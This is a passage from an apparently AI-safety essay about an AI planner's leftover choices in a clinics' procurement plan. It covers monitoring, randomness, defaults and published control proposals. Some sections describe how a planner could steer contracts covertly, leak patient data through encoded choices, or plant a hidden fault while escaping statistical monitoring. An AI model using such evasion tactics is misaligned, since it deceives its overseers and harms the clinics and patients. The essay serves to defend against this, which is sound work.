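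A vendor may also influence the planner directly. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite the description of one product, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but the most successful one added 23.6 points. If the planner suddenly starts choosing vendor C, the overseer should check whether vendor C has changed its product description.

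The planner may also have good reasons for its choices. In Chu and Hou's experiments, when the products differed in quality, product features explained 82% of the variation in the models' choices. Fable's favourite tool changed in 13 of 20 categories when the rest of the project's software changed, as one would expect if Fable was choosing compatible tools.

The overseer can allow for known reasons by calculating a separate reference for each plan. Allouah and colleagues did this with a statistical model that estimates how price, rating, number of reviews, position and labels each affect a product's chance of selection. For the clinics, such a model might predict that vendor C would win 30% of the contracts in which it is cheapest and 8% of the others. If vendor C wins far more than that, price doesn't explain the difference, but something the overseer didn't record might, such as the quality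 of its customer support. Allowing for more reasons also makes it easier for a planner to disguise steering as a choice made for one of those reasons.

### How a planner can stay unnoticed

Monitoring can't show whether any single choice was fair, so it doesn't protect against harm from a single plan. If the planner includes the hidden software fault in its first plan, the appointment book will be on the public web before there is anything to test.

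A planner can also steer only the choices that matter most. Suppose it gives Vendor C the largest of every forty contracts and chooses fairly in the rest. Vendor C's expected number of contracts per forty rises from 5 to about 5.9. The overseer would need about 1,480 plans to detect the increase, and by then the planner would have steered 37 of the largest contracts.

The planner can even keep the totals exactly right. If vendor C wins five of forty contracts, its share is 12.5%, but those could be the five most valuable contracts. An overseer who compared the winners with the contract values would notice at once, because five contracts picked at random would have only a 1 in 658,008 chance of being the five most valuable. But the overseer has to think of making that comparison. If the planner is influenced by something less obvious, such as which clinics treat a rival firm's employees, the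 overseer may never test for it.

Monitoring is even weaker against leaks. Research on steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material, shows that some encoded leaks don't change how often each option is chosen, so a test of those frequencies can't detect them.

### What does monitoring still add?

Monitoring limits how often a planner can steer in the same direction without being noticed. For a vendor named in advance, with the same 5% and 80% standards as before, the smallest share that the overseer can reliably detect falls as the record grows:

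| Plans recorded | Smallest detectable share, if a fair share is 12.5% |
|---|---|
| 40 | 27% |
| 400 | 17% |
| 4,000 | 14% |

If a planner gave vendor C all forty contracts, vendor C would get 35 more than its fair share of five. If the planner kept vendor C's share to 15% to avoid detection, vendor C would get only one extra. Monitoring therefore reduces harm a lot when the harm comes from many small choices adding up, but only a little when a single contract is enough to cause it.

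The record can also show which choices need a stronger remedy. After a few dozen plans, the overseer might find that the choice of region stays close to the reference, while the planner picks one vendor far more often than price or quality can explain. The overseer can then take the choice of vendor away from the planner without settling whether the planner meant to favour that vendor. Blankenstein and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind for choosing between online tools. It narrows the list to the tools that can handle the request, then picks one uniformly at random. This substantially reduced the bias, and the remaining tools could still handle most requests.

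## Which remedy suits which choice, and at what cost?

An overseer can use different remedies for different choices in the same plan. This makes sense for the clinics' plan, which includes one choice that decides where most of the budget goes and ten settings that hardly anyone will notice.

### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Against leaks | Against steering | What the overseer must trust | Main cost | Typical failure |
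|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-approval | Leaves fewer choices open but rarely reveals a message | Catches bad options, not biased picks among good ones | Reviewers' attention | Hours of work per plan | Reviewers approve by reflex |
| Canonical rule | Stops them if the menu doesn't depend on the secret | Stops it for a given menu | Whoever writes the rule | Often selects a mediocre option | The planner words the plan to suit the rule |
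| Overseer-supplied randomness | Stops them on the same condition | Holds each option to its share of the menu | The source of the random bits | Ignores quality and sometimes selects a harmful option | Padded menus and repeated draws |
| Trusted component | Stops them if the component can't learn the secret | Depends on the component's own aims | The component | Its time, or its mistakes | The planner writes a condition that only one option meets |
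| Monitoring | Does very little | Limits repeated steering, after the fact | The log and the reference distribution | Many plans before a result | The planner steers only a few important choices |

The right remedy depends mostly on who can see the result of a choice and how much the options differ in quality. If an outsider can see the result and the options are about equally good, a fixed rule has almost no downside. If telling the options apart takes judgement, someone has to judge them, preferably someone who can't see the patient records.

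### The clinic plan, choice by choice

| Residual choice | Bits | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten settings | 10.0 | Published defaults |
| Order of the clinics | 6.9 | A random draw, unless medical need dictates it |
| Vendor | 3.0 | A person who sees the whole menu |
| Hosting region | 2.0 | The same person |
| Total taken from the planner | 21.9 | |

The overseer publishes the default settings before the planner starts work. Some clinics will want exceptions, which should come directly from the receptionists. If the planner could request one exception per plan, it could choose none or any one of the ten, which would give it back log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. With up to two exceptions, it would get back 5.8 bits.

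Before the order of the clinics is drawn at random, a doctor tells the overseer whether any clinic has to go at a particular time. If one must go first, the draw covers the 24 possible orders of the other four. The planner shouldn't decide which clinics need particular times, because it could dictate the entire order by inventing medical needs.

A purchasing manager with no access to patient records writes down the selection criteria before opening the offers, then chooses the vendor and the region. Reading the twelve options for one clinic group takes 36 minutes, at three minutes each. Doing this for forty groups would take 24 hours, compared with 310 hours to approve every step of every plan.

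The overseer logs each menu of options, the result and how it was reached, then compares the log with those of other plans. The log includes the manager's choices, since a manager can favour a vendor too.

### What the planner still controls

The planner now settles none of the 21.9 bits of listed choices, but it still writes the abstract plan, and the list doesn't cover how that plan is worded. If the plan has a hundred sentences and the planner can phrase each in two equally good ways, the text can carry 100 bits. The simplest precaution is to keep the plan inside the clinics and send the vendor a standard order form.

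If the vendor has to see the plan, another model could paraphrase it first. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks whether anyone can prove limits on how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. Because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a message hidden in the choice of facts could get through. The agenda also doubts that language models could easily learn cryptographically strong ways of hiding messages, which usually require much deeper computation than a model performs internally. But a planner that shares a list of ten patients with its reader can hide a message without such methods.

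The planner may also influence which options the manager can choose from. If it compiles the list of vendors, it can include only weak alternatives to the one it prefers, and an honest manager will then choose that vendor on merit. Having vendors apply directly to the overseer prevents this.

Descriptions also affect choices. In Allouah and colleagues' tests of AI shoppers, rewording a product's description could by itself increase its sales. People may be harder to sway, but the overseer can avoid relying on that by giving the manager the vendors' own answers to a standard form, in random order.

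Finally, the planner may control when each step starts. A scheduling program that starts every step at a fixed time removes most of that freedom.

### How the remedies affect one another

A random draw makes monitoring easier because the overseer knows the exact reference distribution. The clinic at the top of each list should go first in a fifth of the plans, or about eight out of forty. If it went first in sixteen, the overseer would have good reason to suspect interference, because a fair draw would produce that many or more only about 0.3% of the time and differences in quality couldn't explain the result. Published defaults make monitoring easier still, since any setting that differs from its default is either a recorded exception or a violation.

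Taking a choice away from the planner also cuts off evidence of what the planner prefers. Once the manager chooses the vendor, the log shows only the manager's preferences. The overseer could ask the planner what it would have chosen and record the answer without acting on it, but that answer may not match what the planner would have done. When Twist and colleagues asked models to recommend programming languages, the recommendations rarely matched the languages the models used.

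A reviewer who must approve the result of a random draw can regain some control over the choice by rejecting results. For example, if the reviewer rejects every clinic order that doesn't start with the largest clinic, it takes five draws on average to get an acceptable one, and the reviewer has then chosen 2.3 of the 6.9 bits that specify the order. Reviewers should therefore remove unacceptable orders before the draw, and afterwards reject a result only because of a new fact.

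A draw hides exceptions that a fixed rule would expose. Suppose that in one plan out of ten, a clinic has to go first for medical reasons, and that each of the five clinics is equally likely to be the one. If the remaining plans used alphabetical order, an outsider who saw clinic D go first would know that the reason was medical. If they used a draw, clinic D would go first in a fifth of all plans, and the outsider could put the chance of a medical reason at only 10%. A draw therefore suits the clinic order better than a fixed rule does.

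A person can also make part of a choice and leave the rest to a draw. The manager could narrow the eight vendors to the best three and pick one of them by draw. If the planner persuaded the manager that vendor C was best, it would win a third of the contracts instead of all of them, but the clinics would sometimes get the third-best vendor.

### A single plan that can't be undone

Suppose the clinics' plan ends by deleting the old appointment system, including records that exist nowhere else. Monitoring can't help because there is only one plan. A random draw reduces the chance of the hidden software fault from certainty to 1 in 256, but the overseer may find that too high.

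The protections against leaks work as well for one plan as for many. For example, settings that follow published defaults can't encode the ten diagnoses even in a single plan.

Re-approval also becomes practical, since 155 reviews take less than one working day. Once the manager, the defaults and the draw have reduced 3,932,160 completions to one, the overseer can have staff test that version for a week with invented patients. If such a trial reveals nine out of ten faults, the remaining risk from the hidden fault is about 1 in 2,560.

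Keeping the plan reversible would be better still. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a design in which a program checks each action before an AI system takes it. The program has to confirm that a backup controller could very probably still return the system to a safe state after the action. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over. For the clinics, the backup is the old appointment system, and the check is whether receptionists could go back to using it the next morning. Deleting the old system fails this check, so the overseer could postpone the deletion for a year and have two people approve it.

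UK AISI's alignment agenda suggests another approach for high-stakes settings, which is to average over many of a model's outputs so that nobody acts on any single one. That would dilute an occasional bad answer, but it wouldn't help against a planner that favours vendor C in every answer, because the average would favour vendor C too.

### Ten thousand routine plans a day

Suppose the planner writes ten thousand plans a day, each with 21.9 bits left open. Together they could carry 219,000 bits a day, or about 27 kilobytes. Even a three-minute look at each plan would take 500 hours, a day's work for more than sixty people. Approving every step of every plan would take nearly 9,700 people.

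At this scale, people can approve the rules but not the individual plans. They could spend a few weeks comparing vendors and shortlist three for the year. A program could then draw one of the three for each plan, and another could apply the default settings and check that nothing had changed them.

The large number of plans also strengthens the case for defaults. If one combination in 256 has the hidden fault, drawing the details separately for each plan would produce about 39 faulty plans a day out of ten thousand. A single default would probably not have the fault, and staff could test it thoroughly before use. They could then try it on a hundred plans before using it for all of them, because a mistake in a default affects every plan.

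Small permitted risks add up too. One of Dalrymple's example specifications requires that an AI system have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If that limit applied to each plan, a system just within it that carried out 10,000 plans a day could harm someone about once a day. UK AISI adds that learning theory usually treats such failures as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose where they occur. A model that did this could stay within the limit and still direct the harm at particular people.

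Monitoring works best at this scale. If the planner still chose among all eight vendors, the overseer could usually detect a rise in vendor C's share from 12.5% to 13.3%, or about 83 extra contracts, from one day's record. With a year's record, the overseer could detect a rise of about 0.04 percentage points, or roughly 1,600 extra contracts out of 3.65 million.

If the planner still writes the menus, a person can also check ten random menus a day, which takes about six hours at 36 minutes each. Anyone with an independent list of vendors can spot a missing or duplicated vendor in a single plan, which isn't possible with a biased choice. If the planner tampered with one menu in a hundred, the person would have about an 89% chance of checking at least one tampered menu within 22 working days.

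### Who settles the details in published proposals?

Several proposals for controlling advanced AI separate planning from acting. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against relying on one agent for both. He would have various AI models propose plans, most of which would be discarded. Independent critics would help select a plan, and separate agents would carry it out in small steps within set budgets and schedules. In his example of travel planning, the agent's limited task is to make the reservations.

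This resembles handing the details to a trusted component, but Drexler relies on diversity and monitoring rather than on any one component being trustworthy. He gives no rule for choices that the selected plan leaves open. If that plan is to book a hotel near the station, the agent that makes the reservation presumably picks the hotel.

A commenter on the article suggested silently asking ten to twenty other models for their plans and checking that none differs significantly. That could expose a bad plan when there is only one good answer. But when eight vendors are acceptable, honest models may choose different ones, and models with the same habit will choose the same one. In Chu and Hou's experiment, three models all picked the real brand.

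In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad (David Dalrymple) gives randomness an explicit role in choosing a policy, or strategy for acting. AI services first help people build a formal model of the world and express what they want. A program called a bargaining solver then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy, and selects one where no stakeholder could gain more without making another worse off. The selection uses random numbers from a verifiable source such as drand, a public service that publishes them at regular intervals. Stakeholders then review the result and decide whether to deploy it.

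The planner couldn't choose or predict those random numbers, but they only help determine which policy is selected. That policy works at a high level of abstraction and sets the goals of the short-lived task policies that handle the details, so it still controls many of the residual choices. Stakeholders also review the result after the draw, and davidad sets no limit on how often they may reject it and draw again. He now calls this 2022 draft largely outdated and refers readers to Safeguarded AI, the programme he later designed at ARIA, a British government research agency.

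In Safeguarded AI, as Dalrymple first described it, no one deploys an AI system until a simple program has checked a mathematical proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome is below an agreed limit. People audit the assumptions behind the proof, and groups of stakeholders decide whether to go ahead. Such a proof rules out unsafe systems but doesn't determine which of the safe ones to use. According to a footnote, even a fully transparent model of the world has free parameters, which can hide bias when the model describes something like crime. A plan's open details can hide bias in much the same way.

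Dalrymple's specifications could, in principle, help against leaks because they can restrict how likely an outcome is, including in hypothetical alternatives, and not only the properties of single runs. For example, an overseer could require that the probability of each setting being on stay the same whether or not a particular patient has the diagnosis. Pfau and Irving trace the game between Alice and Bob in *Unexploitable search* to a suggestion by Dalrymple, and they link to a talk on how the problem bears on his programme.

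The programme has since moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026 version). ARIA (2025) explains that many of the AI capabilities it had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. The cancelled work included training the verified systems, and that training would also have determined which of the many acceptable systems emerged.

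Ammann wants people to be able to see where specific choices came from. The planned software would keep abandoned lines of work as well as successful ones, so a reviewer could see which alternatives an AI system had tried, though not those it had ignored. She also calls for research on how to combine different groups' preferences, but gives no rule for choosing among options that all meet the specification.

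UK AISI addresses residual choices most directly. In its alignment agenda, it asks researchers to define unexploitable search mathematically and to test training methods on datasets that pair a task with a hidden adversarial aim. Its later list of research questions adds a simple benchmark for exposing the problem and a protocol in which one team attacks and another defends. These projects aim to change how the model chooses. Neither list covers when an overseer should take the choice away from the model instead. That omission is understandable for code, where nobody can list all the options, but it leaves out simpler choices such as the clinics' vendor and region.
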